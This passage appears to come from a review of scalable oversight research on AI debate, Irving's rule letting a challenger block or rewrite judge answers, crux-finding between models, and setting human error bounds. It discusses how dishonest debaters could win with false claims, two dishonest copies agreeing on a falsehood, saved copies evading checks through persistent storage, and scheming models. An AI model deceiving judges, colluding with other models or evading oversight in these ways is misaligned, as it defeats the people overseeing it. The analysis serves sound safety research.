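It is less clear what this means for a human judge. Most of the 23 bits only specify where to look, so the judge makes one small check. But a person can't judge a claim about an experiment from three bits, and may have to read several pages to understand what the claim means. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the bad step. If their computing power is limited, he may miss it, and obfuscated arguments become possible again. The paper leaves open whether the result still holds in that case, and whether debates between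 real language models need so few checks.

If real debates came close to this efficiency, developers could take much more care over each question, though this is an inference and not part of the theorem. At one minute per step, a person would need about 16,700 hours to check a million steps. If the judge had to check only one step, a developer could have seven experts each spend an hour on it with good search tools, for a total of seven hours. That should remove many careless mistakes, but not those that all seven experts share.

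### Looking for the source of a disagreement together

Debate gives each side a reason to persuade the judge even when that side is wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the assigned sides with a joint search for the crux, the specific premise or step that explains why two models gave different answers. In each round, the models discuss the crux, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model reads the exchange and chooses the final answer.

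The researchers tested this with two pairs of models and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level or above, and chose ones where the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to keep defending its original answer. The table shows the judges' average accuracy and the score a judge would have got by always following the stronger model in each pair.

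| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate explanations | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Joint search | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The joint search beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, and eight of these differences were statistically significant. But with GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better when they read a separate explanation from each model. Overall, the joint search also did slightly worse than always following the stronger model. The results are therefore stronger evidence that this version of debate worked badly with weak judges than that the joint search worked well.

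The judges had little left to decide because the two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so nearly all of its mistakes came from what Jiang and colleagues call "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the wrong answer. GPT-4o was especially quick to change its answer. In 50% of its recorded moves it switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in another 36% from the right answer to a wrong one.

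The joint search also lost its advantage with stronger judges. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the truth, which is the experiment's most important limitation for safety. They write that a dishonest model would leave debate and the joint search similarly vulnerable, but this seems too generous to the joint search. In a debate, Bob gains by exposing Alice's lie, whereas in the joint search two copies of a dishonest model could agree on a falsehood and present it to a judge who almost always accepts what they agree on. The researchers also didn't train the models on the judge's verdicts, so nobody knows how the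 method would hold up under such training.

A developer might still use the joint search to prepare for a debate. The models could find the crux together, and two opponents could then argue about it in front of the judge. The judge would consider a narrower question, and each side would still have a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues did not test this combination.

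## How would a rule that lets a debater block claims work?

If the judge firmly believes that 91 is prime, better turn-taking or cross-examination won't help Bob defeat Alice's false count of the primes. For such cases, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes letting Bob replace the judge's answer with his own on a small share of questions, which he must commit to before the debate begins. Irving, who co-wrote the 2025 safety case sketch, offers this as a theoretical idea, without experiments.

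### What the rule assumes about people

Irving treats human judgement as a function, H, that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, because people don't all answer a question the same way. If 80 out of 100 people would call a step in an argument sound, H gives "sound" a probability of 80%. It is simplest to treat the most common answer as H's answer, since we can find it by asking enough people. By this definition, people make a systematic error when the most common answer is wrong.

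The costly procedure M consults people about every leaf claim. Its result is written M(H) because it depends on their answers. If people are systematically wrong about some leaf claims, M has to work around their mistakes by asking different questions, which Irving considers a demanding requirement. A more realistic starting point is a simpler procedure, N, which would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with the errors they actually make. The new rule is supposed to make N safe despite those errors.

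It can do so only if people's errors are limited in some way. Irving's candidate assumption, called G, is

Pr[H is wrong on x] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ.

Here μ is a collection of questions with their frequencies, and ε is an upper limit on the share of them that people get wrong. If ε is 2%, people have at most a 2% chance of misjudging a question drawn at random from μ. Nobody has to know which questions people misjudge. Developers may be able to handle known errors in other ways, such as correcting the answers themselves. Choosing μ and ε is itself a hard problem.

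### What Bob may do

Bob chooses a classifier, R, which marks every possible question with a 1 or a 0. Irving sets two conditions:

- **Rewrite:** if the debate puts a question x to the judge and R(x) = 1, Bob may change the answer to anything he likes.
- **Infrequent:** R may mark at most a share ε of the questions in μ, so Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε.

Without the second condition, Bob would mark every question and defeat every claim, true or false. If ε were zero, he could not mark any question that comes up in μ, and the debate would go ahead as usual.

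Bob also has to choose R in advance. A recursive debate ends at a single leaf claim, so if he could wait until then, he would need to overrule only one answer and could always say it belonged to his 2%. The limit therefore has to cover all the questions the debate might have reached.

Bob can't write R out as a list. Even for questions only 20 binary digits long, the list would have about a million entries, and each extra digit would double it. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead, as in cross-examination. The developer saves the copy, called Cliff, once Bob has seen the question under debate, and can then ask Cliff whether he would overrule the answer to any leaf question. Cliff restarts from the same saved state each time, so he can't adjust his answers to how the debate is going. Alice and Bob both argue after Cliff is saved, so they can know what he will say.

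To check the limit, the developer draws questions from μ and counts how many Cliff would overrule. A sample of 10,000 would almost always be enough to distinguish a copy that overrules 2% of questions from one that overrules 3%. The check uses no human judgement, but Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal beforehand.

### Why a false claim loses

Suppose that assumption G holds and Alice makes a false claim. The argument that Bob can defeat it is short:

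1. The questions people get wrong make up at most a share ε of μ, so Bob may choose an R that marks exactly those questions.
2. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, Bob replaces the wrong answer with the right one. People already answer all the others correctly.
3. The debate now runs as if people made no errors, and N is safe in that case, so Alice's claim fails.

In the primes example, Bob marks 91 and changes "prime" to "not prime". Alice can no longer hide the extra prime there, so she loses with her false total of 82,026.

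A more general version of the argument also shows which claims can win. Let H′ be any set of answers that differs from people's answers on at most a share ε of the questions in μ. By choosing what to mark and what to write, Bob can turn H into any such H′. So Alice can win exactly when

N(H′) accepts her claim for every H′ with Pr[H′(x) ≠ H(x)] ≤ ε.

If G holds, one of these sets is the fully correct one. So if N accepts a claim for all of the sets, it accepts the claim when every answer is correct, and the claim is true. Irving's version of the result is that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-share of questions. It is less clear what happens when their computing power is limited.

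In principle, a developer could get the same guarantee without a debate by running N on every permitted set of answers. But the primes example has about a million numbers, and the number of ways to choose 2% of them has more than 44,000 digits. The debate instead lets Bob choose the set, and he has a strong incentive to pick the most damaging one.

### Which true claims also lose

The rule doesn't require Bob to use his power honestly. He can replace right answers with wrong ones, and the judge can't police this, because the rule is meant for questions the judge may get wrong. True claims therefore have to hold up even when Bob tries to block them.

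A debater can't successfully defend an exact count of primes under the blocking rule, because the total depends on every leaf and one wrong answer is enough to overturn it. If Alice gives the true total, 82,025, Bob can let the judge's mistake about 91 stand. Even if the judge made no mistakes, Bob could mark 97 and declare that it is not prime. Both the false total and the true one lose, so training no longer rewards the false one, but it doesn't reward the true one either.

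Alice can still win with a less precise claim. Suppose that every number is equally frequent in μ and that ε is 2%, so Bob may overrule 20,971 numbers. The judge's beliefs imply that there are 82,026 primes. Bob can lower this to 61,055 by striking out real primes, or raise it to 102,997 by adding false ones. A claim that there are between 61,000 and 103,000 primes holds whichever numbers he overrules. Training under this rule would push Alice towards answers that allow for the judge's possible errors.

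Other true claims may have no version that survives. In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai replaces people with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program eventually stops. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. The answers that bear on this program make up a tiny fraction of μ, so Bob can overrule them all. Alice then loses a true claim that she can't prove by herself, even though the oracle never makes a mistake. Bob can do the same to an argument that rests on thousands of leaf claims, if together they make up less than ε of μ.

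### A worked example

Suppose ε is 2% and people judge all the relevant questions correctly. Alice truthfully claims that a new training method makes a model more honest. Her only evidence is a measurement of the model's internal activity, and questions about how to read such measurements make up 0.5% of μ. Bob marks all of these questions, answers that the measurement shows nothing, and wins using only a quarter of his allowance.

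Now suppose that Alice has three independent lines of support: the internal measurement, the model's behaviour in tests, and a comparison with models known to lie. Any one of them would establish the claim, and each rests on a different 1% of the questions in μ. Bob would need to overrule 3% of the questions to defeat her, but he can overrule only 2%, which covers two of the lines. Alice knows which two he has marked and argues from the third.

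The example makes the generous assumption that, in each line of support, Alice can always swap one leaf claim for another of the same kind, so Bob has to overrule the whole 1% to defeat that line. If the line depended on one specific question, he could defeat it by marking only that question, a tiny fraction of the 1%.

The order of moves also matters. Alice is safe because Bob has to choose R before she settles on one line. If she had to settle first, he could spend 1% on that line and win.

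The table shows how the result changes with the structure of the argument. In every case the claim is true and ε is 2%.

| What Alice's claim rests on | Share Bob must overrule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of leaf claim, 0.5% of questions | 0.5% | Alice loses |
| Three kinds, 1% each, all of them needed | 1% | Alice loses |
| Three kinds, 1% each, any one sufficient | 3% | Alice wins |
| The same, but all three share a premise from another 0.5% | 0.5% | Alice loses |
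| The same three kinds, but people already misjudge one | 2% | Alice loses |

A shared premise is a realistic worry. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that an AI could supply many pieces of evidence that seem independent but come from the same source. If all three of Alice's lines assume that the model did not know it was being studied, together they are little better than one. The blocking rule at least gives Bob a strong reason to look for such a premise, since overruling it is the easiest way to win.

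The last row shows that a true claim may need more support than ε suggests. People may already be wrong on 2% of questions, and Bob can add another 2% elsewhere. To be sure of winning, Alice would need an argument that survives errors on 4% of questions, or five separate lines of 1% each.

### Two other measures of a fragile argument

Other theorists have also concluded that an argument resting on human judgement should tolerate some wrong answers, but they count those answers differently. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a procedure ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most an ε-share of the answers to its own questions change. A procedure that asks 1,000 questions and is 2%-robust can therefore absorb 20 wrong answers, but it isn't safe from Bob, who can change all 1,000 answers if the questions are all of a kind that makes up 0.5% of μ.

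Chen and colleagues suggest making a procedure more robust by repeating a question in different words or taking the majority answer of several people. This should work against scattered mistakes but not shared ones. It also gives little protection from Bob, who can mark all the versions of a question together.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either dispute a subclaim or try to show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he shows that it is, she loses at once.

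Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. If she counts 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single bad one overturns her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. If she counts two thirds of the papers as supporting it and her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be bad. Bob can then check one of them at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one.

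If ρ is the maximum sensitivity the rules allow and the debate has d levels, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates would very probably expose the lie. With a ρ of 50, as in the argument from 50 papers, it would be 1 in 125,000. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that only asks people questions, without examining how they reach their answers, needs a number of questions that grows in proportion to ρ^d. Some of the loss from turning away fragile arguments may therefore be unavoidable.

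This protocol is easier for Bob than the blocking rule because he only needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together, not know which subclaim is false. But Li and colleagues treat the human answer at the leaf as correct, so Bob loses if most people misjudge the paper he picks.

### Blocking a question and rewriting its answer

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes a looser rule than Irving's. They say only that a debater may block claims, without setting a limit on how many or explaining what happens to the debate afterwards.

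The difference between blocking and rewriting can decide who wins. Suppose an AI company has a monitor that flags 99% of sabotage and 1% of harmless actions, and that one action in 1,000 is sabotage. Then only about 9% of flagged actions are sabotage. Suppose also that the judge overlooks how rare sabotage is, so believes nearly all flagged actions are sabotage, and that no explanation changes the judge's mind.

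If Alice's argument needs the false premise that most flagged actions are sabotage, Bob can stop her either by blocking the question, which leaves her premise unsupported, or by rewriting the judge's "yes" as "no". But suppose Alice makes some other false claim, and the judge wrongly rejects Bob's best objection, the true statement that most flagged actions are harmless. Bob could establish the objection by rewriting the answer, but blocking the question would only remove the wrong answer. His objection would remain unproved, so Alice's claim might stand. For yes-or-no questions, blocking is as strong as rewriting only if every blocked question counts in Bob's favour.

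Blocking gives a more honest record than rewriting, because it leaves the question open, while a rewritten question may contain a false answer that Bob supplied. But Bob can also use blocking to escape a losing debate. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a blocked debate 0, he gains by blocking whenever he expects to lose. Without a limit, he would block every well-supported claim, and Alice would learn nothing from making such claims.

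*Can we trust the judge*, an untested proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have a third model block claims instead of a debater. This model, trained on data from psychology experiments, would score each subclaim for how likely it is to exploit a human bias. If the score passed a threshold, the system would either withhold the subclaim from the judge or show it with a warning. The third model isn't competing in the debate, so it has less incentive than a debater to block true claims on purpose. But the proposal does not limit the share of subclaims the model can withhold, and it acknowledges that the model may flag too much or miss subtle manipulation. The warning looks like the weaker option, since spotting a trick did not make judges more accurate in Liu and colleagues' detective debates.

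Nobody has yet worked out how either version would fit with prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind. UK AISI's list of open problems includes whether the estimator could prevent questions that exploit systematic human bias.

### Why only the challenger has the power

The safety case sketch uses the word "debaters", which could include Alice, but Irving gives the power only to Bob. If Alice had it too, the guarantee would fail. When she makes a false claim in a recursive debate, a strong opponent can usually trace it to one false leaf claim, which a good judge would reject. Alice could mark that kind of claim in advance and change the judge's "no" to "yes". If such claims made up 0.5% of questions, marking them all would use only a quarter of a 2% allowance. Even if she could only block claims, she could keep the judge from answering the question that would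 expose her.

The rule lets Bob, not Alice, block claims because the safety case has to prevent the developer from accepting a false answer. That would happen if Alice misused the power, whereas Bob's misuse loses the developer a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the same choice in prover-estimator debate.

A blocking rule is safe only if the developer does not treat a rejected claim as disproved. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that an experiment shows signs of sabotage, and Bob defeats her by overruling the judge. If the developer then concludes that there was no sabotage, it has still accepted a falsehood.

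One remedy would be to hold two debates. Alice would assert the claim in one and its opposite in the other, and Bob would challenge her in both. She can't have a winning argument in both debates, as long as N never accepts a claim and its opposite on the same set of answers. If she loses both, the developer should treat the question as unresolved, because its answer may depend on judgements that people could be getting wrong.

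## What stands in the way of using the blocking rule?

The blocking rule stops false claims only if people misjudge at most a share ε of the questions in μ, so a developer must decide what μ contains and how large ε should be, and Bob must work out which questions to overrule. Irving offers partial answers to all three problems.

### Which questions should μ contain?

μ could be the questions that people normally answer, or it could be the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have trained to play well. Irving stresses how different these are. Debaters steer towards whatever wins, so a question that hardly ever arises in ordinary work may arise constantly in trained debates.

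The primes example is an extreme case. If μ gives every number below 1,048,576 the same weight, 91 makes up less than a millionth of it, and a 2% allowance easily lets Bob overrule the judge's mistake. But when Alice defends the false total, every well-played debate ends at 91. If μ is instead the collection of questions that these debates put to the judge, 91 makes up all of it, and a 2% allowance is too small for Bob to overrule the judge's mistake.

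As a less extreme case, suppose people always misjudge whether two pieces of evidence are independent but judge everything else correctly. Suppose also that questions about independence make up 1% of a researcher's everyday questions but 30% of the leaf claims in trained debates.

| What μ contains | ε | Share people get wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 2% | 1% | False claims lose |
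| Questions from trained debates | 2% | 30% | False claims can win, because Bob can overrule only one in 15 of the misjudged questions |
| Questions from trained debates | 30% | 30% | False claims lose, but a true claim may have to survive errors on 60% of questions |

The most dangerous mistake would be to mix up the two collections. A developer might measure people's errors on everyday questions, find a rate of 1%, set ε at 2% to be safe, and then apply Bob's limit to the questions in trained debates. This would lead to the outcome in the second row of the table, and the developer couldn't detect the mistake from the measurements.

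Using everyday questions for both purposes makes Bob too powerful. Suppose 80% of the leaf claims in trained debates come from specialised topics that make up only 1.5% of everyday questions. Bob can overrule all of them without using up his 2%. Questions that never come up in everyday life don't count towards the 2%, so Alice could hardly establish any claim, true or false.

Irving writes that people's accuracy on everyday questions is not enough to make debate safe, which is clearly right without the blocking rule. With the rule, if the error bound and Bob's limit use the same μ, false claims should still lose, but true claims can be blocked.

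If no question comes up more than c times as often in trained debates as in everyday work, then people's error rate in the debates is at most c times their everyday error rate. With an everyday error rate of 0.1% and a c of 20, the error rate in debates can't exceed 2%. In the example with 91, however, c is about a million.

A developer could try to keep the debates close to ordinary questions. In an online discussion of the 2025 safety case sketch, Irving described looking for protocols that report uncertainty when the debaters' questions drift too far from those that people usually get right. Irving accepted that this could make the method uncompetitive. People may most need an AI's help with unusual questions, and a system that declines to answer them will lose users to a less careful one.

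A developer can always find out what trained debaters ask by reading their debates, while nobody has a list of the questions AI researchers normally answer and how often each comes up. But the debaters' questions change as training goes on, and Alice has some control over them. The more often she relies on a certain kind of claim, the larger its share of μ becomes, and the more of his allowance Bob needs to block it. So if people misjudge that kind of claim, she has a reason to use it everywhere.

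### Can a saved copy of Bob do the job?

Cliff, the saved copy of Bob, restarts before each question. If he remembered earlier ones, he could hold back while the developer checked his limit and then overrule whatever came up in the debate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) studies this use of saved copies in a protocol with one AI and no opponent. After a restart, the AI's answer about one question can't depend on what anyone asked it about another. The paper warns that this guarantee fails if the AI can access storage that the restart doesn't clear. A developer would therefore have to keep Cliff away from memory files, shared logs and any tool that could carry information from one question to the next. The developer would also have to fix any randomness in Cliff's answers, because a copy that sometimes says yes and sometimes no to the same question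 doesn't define a list.

After a restart, Cliff can still recognise a debate question by its content. If the debate questions look different from the sampled ones, he can overrule only the debate questions. This is again the problem of choosing μ, and no amount of sampling from the wrong μ will reveal it.

The harder problem, which Irving acknowledges, is that Cliff has to think out a great deal in advance. He knows which claim Alice will defend but hasn't seen her argument, so he needs a policy that covers every claim in any argument she might make. She may have many arguments to choose from, and if she splits each claim into ten and the debate can go six levels deep, a single argument has a million leaf claims.

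Bob also has to stay within his allowance while looking at one question at a time. Suppose he overrules people whenever he is at least 90% sure they are wrong. Whether this uses 1% or 10% of μ depends on all the questions he isn't looking at, so he would have to estimate the total beforehand and choose the cut-off to match.

It would be easier if Bob could decide as the debate proceeded, considering only the branch of the argument that the debaters had reached. But if he had a new 2% allowance in each of eight branches, he could exceed the limit by overruling up to 16% of the questions in the whole argument, although only 2% would be visible in any single debate. Giving each branch an eighth of the allowance, or 0.25%, would keep him within the limit but might not be enough, because people's mistakes might all be in the same branch.

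Irving also points out that the same question can come up in different branches. Three lines of evidence about a model's honesty might all depend on whether the model knew that researchers were testing it. If Bob overrules the human answer in one branch and accepts it in another, the whole argument no longer has one set of answers, which the proof that false claims lose relies on. If he overrules it in all three, the developer has to notice that all three branches depend on the same question. Irving thought it might be possible to build Cliff step by step but did not know how.

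### What if the debaters have limited computing power?

Irving's result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, who can pick out any set of questions. In practice, Bob can only pick out sets that he can describe compactly. There are about 10^30 possible questions that are 100 bits long, and almost no set containing 2% of them has a description much shorter than a list of its members.

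This may matter less than it seems, because people's systematic mistakes probably follow patterns. For example, the short description "questions where people ignore how rare something is" covers a great many questions. Isolated mistakes, such as believing that 91 is prime, don't fit a pattern, but Bob can list them one by one if there are few enough. Mistakes that Bob shares are more worrying. If he learned from human writing that contains a mistake, he may not realize there is anything to overrule.

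Limited computing power also makes Bob worse at blocking true claims, since he may fail to find the least demanding set of questions that would defeat an honest Alice. Limits on Bob could therefore make the rule less safe, more useful, or both. Irving's intuition, which he did not hold with confidence, was that something meaningful would still hold. He hoped to combine the rule with forthcoming work on debaters with limited computing power.

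That work appears to be prover-estimator debate, which nobody has yet combined with the blocking rule. The order of moves could make them hard to combine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a strategy for Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which works only once Alice's strategy is fixed. Under the blocking rule, an honest Alice needs to know what Bob has marked before she chooses her line of argument. Both requirements can be met, because a fixed strategy can include a reply to every possible set of marks. But Bob would then have to search for a good set of marks as well as good probabilities, and it is unclear how much computation he would need.

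The protocol in which Bob may object that an argument is too sensitive could be a better starting point. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy in this protocol, whatever the other does, so the proof doesn't depend on who commits first. They also expect this to make training more stable. They conclude that theorists who want debate to handle more problems will have to assume something about human judgement instead of treating it as a black box. Irving's limit on the number of mistakes is a very simple assumption of this sort.

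### Can Bob block everything that bears on one claim?

Even if Cliff works perfectly, Wei Dai's objection about the oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop still applies. Suppose a million other programs, each 100 binary digits long, are relevant to the one Alice makes her claim about. They make up less than one part in 10^23 of all programs of that length, so Bob can overrule the oracle on every one of them and still have nearly all of his 2% left.

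Wei Dai asked whether Bob gets to choose after seeing the claim under debate. Bob does in the version with Cliff. Irving replied to the part of the comment about how to set ε but did not address the analogy.

One response would be to make Bob choose once, before he sees any claim. He could no longer aim his whole allowance at the claim in front of him, so most true claims would survive. In principle he could still defeat every false claim by marking exactly the questions that people get wrong, but he might have no reason to. Suppose people misjudge a kind of question that makes up 1% of μ and decides 1% of debates. Another kind, which people judge correctly, makes up 2% of μ and decides 10% of debates. If Bob wants to win as often as possible, he will use his 2% allowance on the second kind and leave the misjudged questions unmarked. Alice can then win with false claims that rest on those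 mistakes. If she made such claims more often, Bob would switch to marking the first kind, and training might go back and forth between the two. Irving's version avoids this because Bob chooses again for each claim, and to defeat a false one he needs to mark the mistakes it rests on.

Another response is to narrow μ to the topic under debate. Suppose there are 20 topics of equal size. If μ covers all of them, Bob can use his 2% to overrule 40% of any one topic. Narrowing μ limits him to 2% of the topic under debate, which leaves an honest Alice much better off. But the error bound then has to hold in every topic separately. If people make all their mistakes in one topic, they can be wrong about 40% of it and still average 2% overall, so false claims can win in that topic.

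Later theoretical work takes this narrowing as far as it can go. Guan and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, count errors only among a calculation's own questions, so a huge number of irrelevant questions can't dilute the count. Both treat the human answers as correct, but their definition of a robust calculation could also allow for human mistakes, whether random or systematic. If the result stays the same when any 4% of the answers change, then roughly, people can be wrong about 2% and a dishonest AI can misreport another 2% without changing it. But people have to answer 98% of the questions in each calculation correctly, even when an AI designed the calculation.

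Wei Dai, who wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, chose a case that is especially hard for Alice, because whether one program stops often reveals little about whether another does. Research arguments rely more on general methods, and Bob would use up a lot of his allowance if he tried to block every question about, say, statistics. But research arguments also depend on particular facts, and blocking questions about those uses little of his allowance. For example, "Did the seventeenth experiment use the right data?" is a negligible share of any broad μ, and Bob can overrule every question about that experiment.

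The developer can protect some of these facts by not asking people about them. For example, a program can check which data an experiment used, and Bob's power covers only human answers. But no program can check whether a particular experiment supports a particular conclusion, so that judgement remains exposed. The objection therefore seems close to fatal if μ covers everything people might be asked. It is much weaker if μ covers only a narrow area and people are reliable throughout it.

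### How large should ε be?

False claims can win if ε is smaller than people's true error rate, but Bob can block almost anything if it is much larger. Wei Dai asked how an experiment could find the right value for ε when many of the questions have no known answers.

One advantage of the blocking rule is that it requires far fewer test judgements. Without it, guarding against a liar who can reach 300 claims takes about 17,500 judgements in a row without an error. With it, the developer needs to show that mistakes make up less than, for example, 2% of μ. Either 149 correct judgements in a row or 12 errors in a random sample of 1,000 questions would show this with 95% confidence. (Each "judgement" here is the most common answer of several people.) However, it is difficult to know which judgements are errors.

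One of Irving's two answers is to spend much more on a sample of questions. Teams with more expertise and time can answer these again, and the developer can count how often ordinary judges disagree with them. This requires knowing μ, which Irving calls hard, and it would be expensive. If five experts spent a day on each of 1,000 questions, the work would be equivalent to more than 20 years for one person. A large AI company could afford that, but it would have to repeat the work whenever the questions changed.

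A better-resourced team can also make the same mistakes as the judges. If ordinary judges are wrong on 5% of questions, and the experts make the same mistake on 3% of questions, the measured error rate will be 2%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without evidence. A panel of the best physicists of 1880, given a year to consider the question, would probably still have concluded that the aether existed.

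Irving's other answer is for the developer to raise ε until debate stops producing useful work in some area, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving says this option "isn't amazing" but expects developers to set several safety parameters this way.

The result of this procedure doesn't depend on how often people are wrong. If the true error rate is 5% and useful work breaks down at 3%, the developer will settle just below 3%, and false claims will get through. It may also be hard to tell when work has stopped being useful. Test scores show progress in making models more capable, but according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, safety researchers can't directly observe what they care about, which is whether a deployed model will do harm. If they measure progress by the number of claims that survive debate, persuasive false claims will count as progress.

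Still, the developer could use the procedure to conclude that these claims hold unless people are wrong about more than 2% of questions. That is more informative than a verdict with no stated margin, as long as everyone who cites it includes the condition.

### Can trial debates supply the missing number?

Results from the trial debates in mathematics that Buhl and colleagues suggest may not apply to other subjects. This doubt is more serious for the blocking rule, because the developer needs the error rate itself to carry over. It isn't enough for judges who are good in one subject to be fairly good in another.

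*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes test tasks closer to the real ones. Some would be easy for a specialist to check but hard for everyone else, so the specialist's answer can serve as the correct one. Others would come from finished research projects whose results are too recent for the AI to have learned. A developer could take a disputed question from partway through such a project, have judges decide it, and compare their verdict with what the researchers eventually found.

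Both kinds of task probably give too low an error rate. The first leaves out every mistake that specialists make. The second includes only questions that somebody has settled, which are likely to be easier than open ones.

The forum proposal for a third model that screens subclaims also contains a way to describe judges' errors more precisely. It uses signal detection theory, with which psychologists separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily that person says yes. The main measure is

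d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of true subclaims that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who accepts 90% of true subclaims and 30% of false ones has a d′ of 1.8, and so does a judge who accepts 70% of true ones and 10% of false ones. The two are equally good at telling truth from falsehood, but a liar has a better chance with the first, who accepts false subclaims three times as often.

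d′ is most useful when the developer calculates it separately for each kind of claim. If people accept 20% of the true subclaims of some kind and 60% of the false ones, their d′ is −1.1. A negative value means that people accept false claims more often than true ones, which is a systematic error in the sense that matters for debate. A related measure, meta-d′, measures how well judges' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

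Nobody has tested this proposal. It would make trial debates more informative, but only on questions with known answers, because calculating a hit rate requires knowing which subclaims are true. It also can't find a bias in one kind of claim unless someone thought to separate that kind from the rest.

People's error rate also varies with their circumstances. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on Irving's proposal, points out that people make more mistakes when tired, ill, rushed, stressed or manipulated. Some of these conditions cause mostly random errors, whereas manipulation causes errors in the direction the manipulator chooses. If volunteers answer 1% of questions wrongly in a calm trial, but 6% when a trained debater flatters them, an ε of 2% would be too small in practice. So trials need debaters who are trying to win and the same working conditions that judges will face.

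### What if people are wrong about a whole subject?

The rule assumes that mistakes are fairly rare. In the discussion of the safety case sketch, Wei Dai doubted that this is true of philosophical questions, which an advanced AI might raise and which judges might never have considered. People asked such a question may give a confused answer or need a very long time to think, Wei Dai argued, and they easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Debaters could lead judges to such questions during training, by accident or on purpose.

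Irving was more hopeful, arguing that developers can turn part of a subject into code or formal proofs, check the formal version against people's judgement on familiar questions, and then rely less on people for the rest. Wei Dai replied that philosophers have no quick way to become confident in a formal theory, and that theories that looked good at first have turned out to be flawed. One example was decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

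Irving answered with an analogy to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but works well in everyday conditions. Suppose people know only Newton's theory, while the AI also knows the better one. People may be unable to judge the better theory, but a debater could still convince them that a question involves speeds at which nobody has tested Newton's, and they would then decline to answer it. They would lose some of the benefit of the AI's knowledge but avoid a confident mistake. Irving acknowledged that this works only if people can manage without the better theory and competition between AI systems doesn't force them to use it.

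Wei Dai's position seems stronger for the hardest questions. Physicists can state the limits of Newton's theory in terms of speed, size and energy, and can say how far they have tested it. Philosophers have no comparable scale, and judges may not realise that they have gone beyond what they understand. But Irving hoped only that the blocking rule would make developers more likely to notice if they had failed to solve the hard philosophical problems, so that they could still use debate for other questions. That seems reasonable as long as Bob's allowance covers the whole subject that people misjudge. It would not if people were wrong about a subject that makes up 10% of μ and Bob could overrule only 2%.

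A more ordinary version of this problem arises in AI safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a company that uses AI agents to judge whether its next model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, the company could end up with a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. Training rewards the agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people are least likely to catch. The agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and that reviewers therefore don't look for.

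Training removes the agents' mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. If a developer sets ε by measuring people's error rate on the agents' early work, the value will therefore become too low as training continues.

The paper also describes how an assessment can fail even when each piece of evidence is sound on its own. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is not scheming, and each would have had a 30% chance of reaching that conclusion even if the model were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten would be wrong about a scheming model is about six in a million. That chance rises to at least 10% if there is a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption about how models behave. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to produce evidence that depends on a shared false assumption.

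Overruling leaf claims doesn't help if people judge each paper correctly but then combine the papers as though they were independent. The judge has to decide separately whether the papers are independent, so that Bob can overrule that judgement. Such questions would come up in almost every safety assessment, so they could easily make up more than 2% of the questions in trained debates.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* presents an argument rather than measurements, and much of its evidence about current models concerns errors that are still fairly easy to catch. But Irving co-wrote it, and assuming a small ε on the "fuzzy" research tasks it describes would need strong evidence.

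### Has anyone proved more or tried the rule?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an implementation of the blocking rule, a trial of it with human judges, or a proof that extends it to debaters with limited computing power. The closest results use some of its components.

Guan and colleagues have built a working system with saved copies. A program outputs a result, supposedly from a long calculation that consults a judge many times, and must commit to all the judge's answers at the start. If the result is false and the calculation is robust, more than a share ε of those answers must be wrong. A checker can therefore pick some of the questions at random, put them to the judge, and compare the answers. If more than 2% of the committed answers are wrong, 149 random checks will find at least one wrong answer with 95% probability.

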